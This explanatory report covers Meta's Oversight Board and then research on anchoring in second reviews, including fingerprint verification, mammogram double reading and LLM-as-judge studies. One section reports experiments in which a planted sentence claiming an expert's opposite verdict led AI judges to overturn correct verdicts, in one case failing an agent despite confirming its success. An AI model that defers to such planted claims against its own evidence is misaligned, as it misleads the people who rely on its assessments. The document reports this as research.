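The Oversight Board is a body of 21 outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, announced plans for the Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. It picks the few cases it hears. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. Meta added $30 million in 2024, which secured the Board's funding through 2027, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report*. The same trust gave Appeals Centre Europe its founding grant.

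### From an appeal to a ruling

Users can appeal to the Board only after going through Meta's own appeals process without success. They can do so whether Meta removed their post or left up a post they had reported. Meta can also refer cases. The Board decides whether Meta's decision was consistent with its rules, stated values and human rights commitments. It can question Meta, consult outside experts and invite public comments, so it often has more information than the original reviewers did.

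The Oversight Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but it can reject it.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of decision. In a standard decision, the Board examines the case in depth and makes recommendations. An expedited decision deals with an urgent situation, and the Board issues it within 30 days of accepting the case. The Board writes a summary decision when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board has selected the case. According to one summary decision reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, a panel of Board members approves these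 decisions without considering public comments, and they set no precedent.

### The Board's record

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023. It issued 65 decisions that year (32 standard, 31 summary and 2 expedited), or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Its annual report does not total the decisions it upheld and overturned, but its online list gives outcomes for many individual cases. The table counts 21 recent decisions from that list, which do not cover all the cases from either year:

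| Year in the case number | Standard, overturned | Standard, upheld | Standard, several posts with no single outcome listed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Of the nine standard decisions with a single outcome, five (56%) went against Meta. The Instagram ban over threats to a journalist counts as upheld, because the Board agreed with Meta on the ban and on all five posts. Including the five summary decisions in the table raises the share to 10 of 14 (71%), because the Board overturns Meta's original decision in these cases even though Meta has already abandoned it.

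Neither percentage is an estimate of Meta's error rate. The Board gives priority to cases that could affect many users, are very important to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). It is therefore unlikely to select routine decisions, whether Meta got them right or wrong.

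Whether the Board overturns Meta may also depend on who brought the case. Among the nine decisions, the Board upheld Meta in all three cases coded as Meta referrals and overturned it in four of the five coded as user appeals. The ninth has a different code. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would make sense because Meta's policy staff have probably studied a case before they refer it, while a user may be appealing a decision that nobody at the company has looked at closely.

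### When Meta reverses itself

The 31 summary decisions in 2024 mean that, in almost half of the cases the Board decided, Meta had reversed its decision after the Board selected the case. The true share may be higher, because the Board sometimes writes a full decision even after Meta reverses itself. It did so in one of its first cases, about an Instagram post on breast cancer symptoms that Meta's software had removed. Meta restored the post and asked the Board to drop the case, but the Board ruled anyway.

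Meta has reversed both removals and decisions to leave posts up. It restored two posts reporting a Kenyan minister's remarks about protesters, in a summary decision that the Oversight Board lists among its 2025 cases. In another summary decision, after the Board raised a user's appeal, Meta removed a comment saying that Romani people "should not exist".

In these cases the user had already appealed to Meta without success. Meta then reversed its decision on the same post, so the internal appeal could probably have caught the mistake. For example, Meta used its hate speech rules to remove an Instagram post about the love stories of older lesbians. In a statement quoted by The Advocate, Meta said that it recognised its error after the Board raised the case, and that the post used the disputed term in a reclaimed, positive sense. A careful reviewer could have seen that from the post.

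The most likely explanation is that Meta reviews cases more carefully when the Board is watching. It may also concede some cases to avoid a full ruling, as an insurer may give in to anyone who appeals, so a reversal does not prove that the original decision was wrong. But ordinary human review can miss even serious violations. Three moderators reviewed a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay, and it stayed up. The Board found that the video broke four of Meta's rules and put the men at immediate risk by revealing who they were.

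The self-reversals can't be used to estimate how often internal appeals fail, because the Board may select posts that look wrongly decided. Many mistakes could still be uncorrected. If one in 100 of the appeals submitted in 2024 involved an equally clear error, about 5,600 deserved to succeed, and the Board's 31 summary decisions dealt with very few of them. Meta could estimate the failure rate by reviewing a random sample of unsuccessful appeals as carefully as it reviews the cases the Board selects.

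### Recommendations and how to count them

The Board can use recommendations to influence decisions about posts it never sees. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

In its five-year review, the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. A few months earlier, its annual report gave a similar figure, 74%, but described it as covering recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on or said it already followed. The Board's breakdown from August 2025 shows how much that definition matters:

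| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

Published information confirmed that 19% of these recommendations were fully implemented and 34% were fully or partially implemented. The first four rows add up to 77%, slightly more than the 74% given in the same report.

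The Board often says in advance what would count as implementation, but Meta sometimes marks a recommendation "complete" without meeting that test. For example, the Board asked Meta to ensure that its Content Library, a tool for studying public posts, was a suitable replacement for an older tool, CrowdTangle. The Board wanted a survey in which at least 75% of researchers, journalists and civil society groups said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta closed the recommendation, citing product updates and user feedback, but reported no survey result.

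Another recommendation asked Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to the new library within three weeks of applying. To check this, the Board asked for a list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation complete after improving the application process. The improvements may have helped researchers, but they don't show that Meta met the three-week target.

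### Measured effects

Some recommendations have had effects that the Board or Meta could measure. During Iran's 2022 protests, Meta treated "marg bar Khamenei" as a threat against the country's Supreme Leader. The phrase can mean "death to Khamenei", but the Board argued that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta agreed to allow it in that context. The number of Instagram posts containing the phrase then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

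The Board also persuaded Meta to relax its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". Meta had removed posts that used the word about people Meta classed as dangerous, and it led to more removals worldwide than any other word. The Board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5% higher after the change.

Both comparisons look at posting before and after a rule change, without a control group. News events could have led people to use either phrase more often, and the Middle East was at war during the period of the "shaheed" study. The rule changes probably left more speech online, but the figures do not show how many of the additional posts Meta would have been wrong to remove.

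The breast cancer case changed Meta's automated enforcement. The Board found that Meta's software was failing to recognise awareness posts when the explanation was text on the image. Meta responded with a new program, called a classifier, that identifies posts about health. Over 28 days in 2023, Meta sent an additional 1,000 pieces of breast cancer content to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The Board does not report how many the reviewers left up, so the number of corrected errors is unknown. Even so, the change gave far more posts a human review in a month than the Board could examine in a year.

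Meta also changed how it handles mistakes that its software repeats automatically. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank of banned material, and software then removes matching copies, whoever posts them. In 2022 the Board found that Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank. It urged Meta to recheck banked content when many users win appeals over it. Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced a system that detects surges of wrongly matched content. If Meta removes an image from the bank after a successful appeal, that can also help people who never appealed.

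The Board also got Meta to let users explain a post when they appeal, for instance by saying that it was satire or that it quoted hatred to condemn it. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals over removals for hateful conduct, and 80% of those appealing added such an explanation. The explanations give reviewers information they might otherwise lack, but Meta would need to compare the accuracy of decisions made with and without them to see whether they help.

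### Accounts, deepfakes and elections in 2026

In June 2026, in its first ruling on an account ban, the Oversight Board wrote that account appeals are "not effective if they run the same decision through the same automated process". Commenters had described losing appeals within moments of submitting them. The Board called for users to be able to give written reasons, and for companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially when someone can lose their account over a single violation.

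The Board also had due-process concerns about the period before the ban. Meta had restricted the Instagram account ten times, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live, which did nothing to prevent threatening posts. The Board thought earlier action, including temporary limits on posting, might have given the account holder more chance to change his behaviour.

The Board still cannot take ordinary users' appeals against account bans. Meta referred both the June case and a new one that the Board announced on 2 December 2026. The new case concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. A human reviewer had found that the picture broke the rules, and the user did not appeal. Many people who commented on the June case complained that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material.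 Reviewing bans that Meta chooses to refer is unlikely to show how often Meta makes that mistake.

In September 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two AI-generated videos. One showed a Scottish councillor appearing to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The councillor and another person reported it, and both appealed when Meta left it up, but no human at Meta reviewed the reports or the appeals. When the Board raised the case, Meta examined the video and decided that it broke no rules and needed no AI label, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026).

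A majority of the Board ruled that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority thought it was aimed at the politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. Members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. The majority wanted a "High Risk" label, some members preferred a milder label, and others would have removed the video as misinformation. Whether an outsider counts this reversal as a correction or a new error depends on whether they agree with the majority or the minority.

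The other video bullied a young Muslim campaigner by manipulating her likeness, and was one of a viral series of similar posts across social media. The Board made nine recommendations across the two rulings, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026). In the councillor's case, the Board called for stronger measures to slow the spread of deceptive AI content and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it.

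The Board can also comment on mistakes without deciding a case. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a non-binding statement criticising Meta for removing the Instagram account of "No Kings", a US protest movement, before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's President Lula during an election. The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. It asked why the movement was not in cross-check, a programme that gives important accounts extra review before Meta acts against them. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics alleged suppression.

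Earlier that month, the Board began research on how platforms should use large language models in moderation. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its new system. The Board announced the research in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) and promised to follow it with guidance for the whole industry. It asks for views on when a model should pass a case to a person, how companies should explain appeals and reviews to users, and how to test and audit the systems. It thinks the models could reduce wrongful removals and improve explanations, but warns that they handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly.

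### Criticism and the Board's replies

The Board issues 65 decisions a year, so it cannot provide a second review for most people who want one. It replies that its recommendations change the rules for billions of users. This is a good answer where Meta acts on those recommendations, as it did by adding AI labels. Facebook users viewed more than 360 million pieces of content with those labels in 29 days in October 2024. But a new rule does not restore the post or account of someone whose appeal the Board never takes up.

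The Board is also slow. It ruled on the councillor video ten months after the user posted it in November 2025. The first account case took four and a half months from selection to ruling, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). The Board can expedite reviews, but it did so for only two decisions in 2024. A reversal after an election or protest may improve the rules for the next one, but it comes too late to help the person who posted.

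Another weakness is that Meta can reject the Board's recommendations. In a summary decision reproduced by CYRILLA, the Board said that wrongful removals under Meta's policy on dangerous organisations were "all too frequent" and cited a related recommendation that Meta had declined. The Board argues that publicising a problem can lead Meta to fix it later, even after refusing at first. Published information shows that Meta has at least partly implemented 107 recommendations, up from 75 in the Board's previous annual report. Still, the Board acknowledges "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize", according to eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*.

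The trust and members' fixed terms protect the Board from losing committed money or members over an unwelcome ruling, but they do not oblige Meta to keep funding it after 2027. The Board also relies on Meta for much of the evidence it needs to judge the company's performance. After Meta wrongly removed posts from opposing sides of the US abortion debate, the Board wanted to know whether the mistakes were isolated or systemic. It asked Meta to regularly publish the data the company uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rules on violence, but Meta has not provided the data.

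## Does knowing the first verdict bias the second reviewer?

The Oversight Board knows what Meta decided before it examines a post, and most of the reviewers described so far also know the first decision. This knowledge can sway them through anchoring, in which a number or answer pulls later judgements towards it even when it is uninformative. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

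A reviewer may also be reluctant to contradict a colleague, or may check less carefully because someone else has already looked. But deferring can be sensible too. Suppose the first decision-maker is right 90% of the time, the reviewer's own evidence is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question with no reason to favour either answer at the outset, the odds are 27 to 7 that the first verdict is right. A reviewer who knows this will affirm. (Appeal courts also have a legal duty to defer, which applies even to a judge who isn't swayed.)

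### Information cascades

A long series of reviews can be nearly worthless if each reviewer sensibly defers to the earlier ones. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains this through informational cascades, which begin when people do best by copying those before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

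Suppose several reviewers answer the same yes-or-no question in turn. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each reviewer has separate evidence that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

1. The first reviewer follows their own evidence, so the odds that this verdict is right are 7 to 3.
2. If the second reviewer's evidence agrees, they give the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and we can assume that the reviewer trusts their own.
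3. Suppose the first two both say "yes". The odds in favour of "yes" are now 7 × 7 to 3 × 3, or 49 to 9. If the third reviewer's evidence points to "no", the odds fall to 49 × 3 to 9 × 7, which is 7 to 3. "Yes" is still the better bet, so the third reviewer says "yes".
4. The fourth reviewer realises that the third would have said "yes" in any case and learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth therefore faces the same odds as the third and also says "yes", as does everyone afterwards.

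Suppose each reviewer sees the earlier verdicts and has evidence of their own that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first two reviewers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, and in either case later reviewers follow them. Otherwise the two disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the process starts again with the next reviewer. A long series therefore settles on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time (9/58), however many more reviewers join. A majority vote of seven reviewers who never saw each other's verdicts would be wrong 12.6% of the time.

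In the model, errors can also become entrenched without anyone being careless. If ten reviewers independently said "yes", the chance that they were all wrong would be about one in 4,800. If each reviewer saw the earlier verdicts first, that chance would be 15.5%. If reviewers also sided with the earlier verdict whenever their evidence was evenly balanced, everyone would copy the first reviewer, and the whole series would be wrong 30% of the time.

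Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. In the example, a reviewer whose evidence was right 90% of the time would have good reason to overturn the two "yes" verdicts, with odds of 81 to 49 in favour of "no". Reviewers could prevent a cascade by passing on their evidence as well as their verdicts. If a reviewer added a note such as "my reading pointed the other way, but I deferred", the next reviewer could count that evidence.

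### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched its databases for a match. An FBI examiner concluded that the print came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

In April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had done their own comparison of the prints and found no match. It sent an examiner to Madrid to explain its conclusion, and on 6 May it arrested Mayfield as a material witness. The court appointed an independent expert, who confirmed the FBI's match on 19 May. That day, the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification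 on 24 May.

Four people had made the same mistake, and the last three knew what the first had concluded. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened said this knowledge had "tainted" the verification. However, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in its investigation published in 2006, thought the unusual similarity of the prints was a major cause. Ten of the features examiners had used to identify Mayfield also helped other examiners identify Daoud. The office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), lists possible bias in the verification among factors that "did not clearly contribute" to the error but could cause other errors.

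The case is therefore better evidence of correlated errors than of colleagues copying each other. A reviewer who knew nothing of the first verdict might have made the same mistake. The office did find bias in the first examiner's work. After seeing features in Mayfield's print, he changed his analysis of the print from the bag to fit them.

The FBI was also less willing to reconsider because Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* quotes the 2006 findings that one examiner "candidly admitted" the laboratory might have been more sceptical about a suspect without these characteristics.

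After Spain named Daoud, the FBI's examiners worked through the night of 23 May and declared that the print was of "no value" for identifying anyone. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General believed that they had not yet fully accepted that the laboratory could have named the wrong person. Their decision left Mayfield under suspicion and undermined the Spanish identification. The FBI reversed that decision weeks later, when three different examiners identified Daoud and each charted about 20 matching points.

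### What the FBI changed

The FBI now has examiners finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's prints, which guards against the circular reasoning that misled the first examiner. The FBI also introduced blind verification, in which a second examiner analyses the prints without knowing the first conclusion. As of 2011, it used blind verification only where it thought the risk of error was greatest, such as when a case depended on a single print. In an ordinary verification, the second examiner still knew the first conclusion and which finger to look at. The FBI required a second examiner to verify every identification, but verifying a decision that two prints did not match was optional.

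If the two examiners disagree, they discuss the case. If that fails, their unit chief makes each of them write out a ridge-by-ridge analysis and study the other's. The dispute can then go to a third examiner and eventually to a special board. This caution about replacing the first verdict makes sense given how accurate examiners seem to be. In a study for the FBI, 99.8% of identifications were right. At that level, if the second verdict always replaced the first, the reviewer would have to correct wrong identifications at 499 times the rate at which they overturned right ones just to keep accuracy from falling.

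The same study offers some support for independent checking. Comparing different participants' conclusions about the same prints revealed every false match and most of the missed ones. However, the participants judged prints for research, without the pressure of a terrorism investigation, and the study covered only key decisions in the process.

### Blind second readings of mammograms

Breast screening provides a larger test, and doctors can find out later which women had cancer. In many European programmes, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and say whether to recall her for further tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women screened in England. For about a third of them, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. If the readers disagreed, a third reader or a group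 decided.

| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls, if the first did* | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls, if the first did not* | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after any disagreement was settled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women found to have cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

*Estimates for a woman's first screening.

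Second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they knew a colleague had done so, but knowing that a colleague had decided against recall made almost no difference. Copying a colleague's recall is a particular problem in this system because nobody else usually looks at a case after two votes for recall. When second readers didn't know the first decision, about two fewer women per 1,000 were recalled, with no clear change in the number of cancers found.

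Blinding may not have caused all of this difference. First readers, who had no earlier verdict to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%). The centres that used blind reading may have had more experienced staff or different patients. Still, Cooper and colleagues found a similar fall in recalls at six centres that used both methods.

In an earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues also describe, a screening programme alternated between blind and non-blind reading each month and recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blind reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for non-blind reading, and fewer women developed cancer between screenings (1.5 per 1,000 against 2.1). But it also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and led to more biopsies that found no cancer. For one common type of needle biopsy, these rose from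 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 women.

Blinding raised recalls in the Netherlands but not in England, probably because the two programmes handled disagreements differently. Blind readers disagree more often, so if every disagreement leads to a recall, more healthy women have tests. A third reader can prevent some of these recalls. When the Dutch researchers later had a third reader settle the disputed cases, blind reading produced slightly fewer recalls than non-blind reading (2.2% against 2.3%). It also found more cancers (6.8 per 1,000 women against 6.3), though this difference could be due to chance.

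Even a blind second reader, who doesn't know the first reader's verdict, raises many false alarms while finding more cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 screenings with blind second readers. The second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 were cancer and 530 were not. According to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*, one southern Dutch region switched from non-blind to blind reading in 2015, which suggests that it considered independence worthwhile.

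### Models shown an earlier verdict

Developers often use language models to score other models' work, and the text they give the scoring model can include an earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with this prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. The previous score may not explain the whole fall, because the prompt also said how many attempts there had been.

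On a creative-writing task where the effect was strong, GPT-4.1 marked the text down by about the same amount whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9, so it seemed to react more to the presence of a failing score than to its size. On a summarisation task, though, lower previous scores led it to give lower scores. Telling the model to ignore previous scores did not reduce the overall effect on that task, and asking it to reason step by step increased it.

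The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages that an older model had sorted into three categories for a compliance check. The older model had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it did not see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did, so knowing the first verdict roughly halved the correction rate. On the other 219 messages, GPT-4.1 got 167 right without seeing a label. When the researchers showed it a wrong label for each message, it switched to that label on 17 of those 167.

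Without seeing any label, GPT-4.1 got 215 of the 441 messages right, compared with 219 for the older model, so blind review did not make it a useful replacement. The experiment also measured only the harm from anchoring. GPT-4.1 never saw the older model's correct labels, which might have kept it from getting some of those messages wrong.

A false first verdict can sway a judge even when the judge can check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and open files to see whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers added one sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the false notes led judges to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten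 right.

In one case the agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then failed the agent anyway, writing that it deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues classified 67–75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges as this kind of over-trust. The two smaller judges more often stopped checking early or invented evidence, so the same remedy would probably not work for every judge.

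The wording of the note mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted more strongly to a claim that the work contained errors than to an instruction to check for them, and more strongly to an expert's opinion than to another model's. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. As with the mammogram readers, reports of a problem were generally more persuasive than reassurance. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work.

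### People reviewing a computer's suggestions

Automation bias is over-reliance on a computer's output, and Brown and colleagues cite research on it in medicine and public administration. In the Mayfield case, his print was one of 20 candidates from the FBI's search system, and some panel members thought the examiners had trusted the system too much. The Inspector General's office disagreed because Mayfield's print was only fourth on the list, the examiners knew that most searches did not produce a match, and the first examiner had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The computer may still have contributed to the error in another way. Searching millions of prints for the closest ones is likely to find strangers' prints that look alike, so the person checking the list gets unusually hard comparisons.

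Findings about people who review other people's decisions may not apply to people who review AI decisions. A clinician may find it easier to contradict a program than a colleague, but may also assume that the program is based on more cases than any person could consider. To measure the effect of seeing the AI's recommendation, researchers can give reviewers the same cases with a correct recommendation, a wrong one or none. If reviewers who see the wrong recommendation make more mistakes than those who see none, the recommendation has misled them.

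An organisation can also ask reviewers to record a verdict before they see the AI's, much as FBI examiners now document a crime-scene print before seeing a suspect's. Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases, a clinician is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 cases, they will disagree on 230, and the AI will be right in 190 of those. A clinician who sees the AI's verdict first and sensibly defers to it will correct none of its errors. If the clinician judges first, someone else can review the 230 disagreements, which will include 40 of the AI's 50 errors.

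When people record their verdict before seeing the AI's, they can still change it afterwards to match, but the organisation can count those changes and check a sample of them. If clinicians are mostly giving up right answers, managers can tell them to keep their original verdict or send the disputed cases to a specialist.

### The case for showing the first verdict

Knowing the first verdict, and especially the reasons for it, can help the second reviewer notice something they would otherwise miss. The first reader of a mammogram may have noticed a faint shadow, and a moderator may have recognised a slur known in only one country. Kapetanovic and colleagues also note that earlier scores can help human raters whose own scores vary a lot. A reviewer hearing an appeal usually has to know the first verdict, because the person appealing is arguing that its reasons were wrong.

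Brown and colleagues' experiment also supports this objection. The contrary note led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts, where the note was true, but also to change 18% of its right verdicts to wrong ones, where the note was false. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the harmful changes to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%. About a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation, and the rest did not reflect better judging.

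Whether the instruction is worth using therefore depends on how reliable the earlier reviewer is. Suppose the model judges 1,000 cases and gets 800 right on its own. If an earlier reviewer with unrelated errors is right 90% of the time, that reviewer will wrongly contradict the model on 80 cases and rightly on 180. If the earlier reviewer is right only half the time, the figures are 400 and 100. Applying the experiment's rates, and assuming that notes which agree with the model change nothing, gives these results:

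| Accuracy of the earlier reviewer | Net change in right verdicts, no instruction | Net change, told not to defer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +40 | +18 |
| 50% | −42 | −8 |

Telling the model to ignore the earlier reviewer's note wastes useful evidence if that reviewer is good and prevents most of the damage if the reviewer is poor. But an organisation often adds a second review because it does not know how accurate the first one is.

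Blind reading of mammograms partly avoids this choice, because the programme keeps both verdicts and compares them once the second reader has decided. The first reader's suspicion still counts, and whoever settles a disagreement can look at the spot that reader found suspicious. This requires a full second examination of every case, plus a third opinion when the readers disagree. In the English data, they disagreed on 3.6% of women when the second reader was blind and 3.4% when not, so blinding added only about two disagreements per 1,000 women.

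## Can a language model correct its own answer when asked to look again?

In intrinsic self-correction, a model receives a question again with its earlier answer and an instruction to look for mistakes. It then keeps or revises the answer, sometimes after writing a critique. It receives no outside feedback on whether the first answer was right, and no new information such as a test result or document.

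In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output over several rounds. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces their results, in which GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its original ones, but gains on reasoning tasks were smaller. This is consistent with what Jie Huang and colleagues found later in 2023, that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) that some of the earlier gains had depended on telling the model when it was wrong.

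Two studies from the summer of 2026 reach seemingly opposite conclusions about whether a second look helps.

### People and models under the same procedure

In July 2026, Tao and colleagues at Amazon published a comparison of people with five language models on three tasks. In the maths task, the people and models were given a question, an answer that might be wrong, and four explanations, and had to choose the explanation that led to that answer. They also guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review, and answered questions about the order of events. The film scores below are mean squared errors (the average squared gap between the guess and the true rating), so lower is better.

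| | Maths, right | Film ratings, error | Order of events, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 83.0% → 88.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% → 74.3% | 1.76 → 1.86 | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% → 77.5% | 2.01 → 2.24 | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 1.59 → 2.06 | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 1.76 → 2.02 | 52.8% → 52.8% |
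| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 1.79 → 1.94 | 53.6% → 52.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. The models barely changed on maths, and all five got worse at rating films.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model revising without new information is in effect answering again. To test this, they had each model answer the questions again without seeing its earlier answer, and compared the results with revision over ten runs. On maths, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when revising. On the order-of-events task, only Claude improved significantly by revising, getting 54.8% right compared with 53.0% when starting afresh, although the paper's text reports no significant gains.

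Simply answering again doesn't explain the film-rating results, because every model did significantly worse when revising than when starting afresh. The models may have drifted towards the ratings they usually give and lost what they had picked up from the particular review. The prompt also contributed to the harm by presenting the earlier answer as another annotator's and asking the model to agree or disagree. When instead told to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and the harm shrank but did not disappear.

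On maths, the models did show some ability to detect their mistakes, since they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. In a version of the test where the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its errors and Claude 37.2%. A model that ruled out its wrong choice and guessed among the other three explanations would correct a third. GPT-4o only matched that rate, and Mistral and Llama corrected about 17%. The models gained 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points over unaided revision, and much of that gain came from keeping at least 97% of their right answers.

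The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks in the table. Tao and colleagues report the test of answering afresh only for models, so people may have improved simply by doing the task twice. The paper's figures on agreement between annotators also combine results from people who revised their own answers and people who revised someone else's. If the accuracy figures do the same, some people had another person's reasoning to work from.

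The five models are also old by late-2026 standards. In an appendix, the researchers tested two newer ones on the maths task, and both got slightly worse. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. At GPT-5-mini's starting accuracy, the correction rate would have to be 30 times the damage rate to keep accuracy from falling.

### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

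A month earlier, Stav and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University had found that self-correction often helped. They tested five models on logic puzzles, difficult reasoning questions, expert-level questions and word games. The largest gains were on the logic puzzles, called SAT (satisfiability) puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and the model must set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold.

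Stav and colleagues report how many answers each model fixed and broke as shares of all questions, which is enough to work out the correction and damage rates:

| Model and task | Right, before → after | Fixed | Broken | *d* | *h* | *d*/*h* | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 50% | 6% | 8.2 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 73% | 0% | no limit | 3.1 |
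| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, multiple-choice reasoning | 42.0% → 47.75% | 15.5% | 9.75% | 27% | 23% | 1.15 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On SAT, Mistral corrected half of its wrong answers and spoiled about one in 16 of its right ones. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku was nearly twice as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy fell by only half a point because few of its first answers were right. At the same two rates, a starting accuracy of 75% would have fallen by more than 23 points.

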